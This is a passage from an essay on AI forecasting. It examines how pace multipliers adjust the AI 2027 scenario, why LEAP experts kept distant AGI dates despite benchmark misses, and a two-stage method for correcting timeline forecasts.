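Using the multiplier assumes that events will follow the scenario at a slower or faster pace, but some may never happen. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and makes computing power a priority. As far as Lifland and colleagues could tell, this hadn't happened by August. If it never does, dividing by 0.75 won't correct the prediction, and if enough predictions fail this way, the scenario stops being a useful guide to later events.

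The pace can also change. AI's effect on the speed of research was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario in both gradings. But in November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's autumn estimate of progress at Anthropic implied an effect as large as the scenario had predicted for five months later. A forecast that extended the measure's slow pace in August would have been wrong within three months. This measure probably matters more for the remaining dates than a company's valuation does, because the later stages of *AI 2027* depend on AI speeding up its own development.

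Survey forecasts are harder to convert into a pace multiplier. The median LEAP expert expected AI to take five years to reach 33 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, and it took weeks. Taken literally, that means progress is more than 50 times as fast as forecast, which would move an AGI date of 2050 to 2026. This result is absurd because the test was tiny and the panel's baseline was nearly out of date. A multiplier is only reasonable when it is based on many measures over a year or more, and even then it should apply only to the parts of the forecast that resemble what was measured.

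### Experts who were wrong about benchmarks but kept distant AGI dates

In spring 2026, after AI had exceeded their forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, LEAP's experts still gave 2050 as their median year for AGI, assuming it came before 2100. Superforecasters gave 2047. They may have failed to learn from their mistakes, or may have had good reason to think that benchmarks are weak evidence of when AI will be able to do most jobs.

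The record gives some support to the first explanation. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress in Steinhardt's contests, the XPT and LEAP, and people who keep erring in the same direction should expect the same error in their other forecasts. LEAP panelists have changed their minds only a little. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This evidence is indirect because the institute did not repeat the question about AGI. The survey also ended four months before the Navier–Stokes solution.

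The case for the second explanation is that expecting high scores and expecting AGI soon are different beliefs. Epoch AI compared participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those who expected it by 2030 generally predicted higher scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate, and those with longer timelines did slightly better. According to Epoch AI, Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, differ largely on how much can be learned from benchmarks. RE-Bench tasks, for example, give quick, clear feedback, while a real research project can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. The absence of large effects on employment also fits the second explanation.

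The XPT doesn't help in choosing between the two. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risks, so the most accurate forecasters didn't lean towards either side. That finding was about catastrophes and may not hold for AGI dates.

Someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to work can reasonably forecast a distant AGI date, but should still be able to predict the score on a benchmark like FrontierMath, even if they consider it irrelevant to most jobs. Forecasters also underestimated revenue and AI's share of work tasks, which are much closer to economic usefulness. Doubts about robotics can't explain the distant dates either, because LEAP's definition of AGI covers only non-physical tasks. The experts should probably have moved their dates earlier, though by much less than their benchmark errors alone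 would suggest.

Conditional forecasts made in advance would have largely settled whether panelists should have revised their AGI dates. If a panelist had said in 2025 that a FrontierMath score above 90 percent in 2026 wouldn't change their date, keeping it after such a score would be consistent. If they had said it would bring the date forward by ten years, they would need to explain why they kept it.

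Without such forecasts, an analyst can split the wait into two stages and correct each using its own forecasting record. Suppose an expert in 2026 expects AI to take eight years to pass any test of office skills, and another 16 to become reliable and adaptable enough to replace most office workers. The expert's overall date is then 2050. If AI's benchmark scores have been improving twice as fast as the expert predicted, the first stage shrinks to four years and the date becomes 2046. If AI's use at work has also been growing a quarter faster than predicted, the second stage shrinks to about 13 years and the date becomes 2043. Applying the benchmark correction to both stages would instead give 2038, 12 years earlier than the original date. Eight of those years would come from the second stage, for which forecasters have far fewer resolved questions to learn from.
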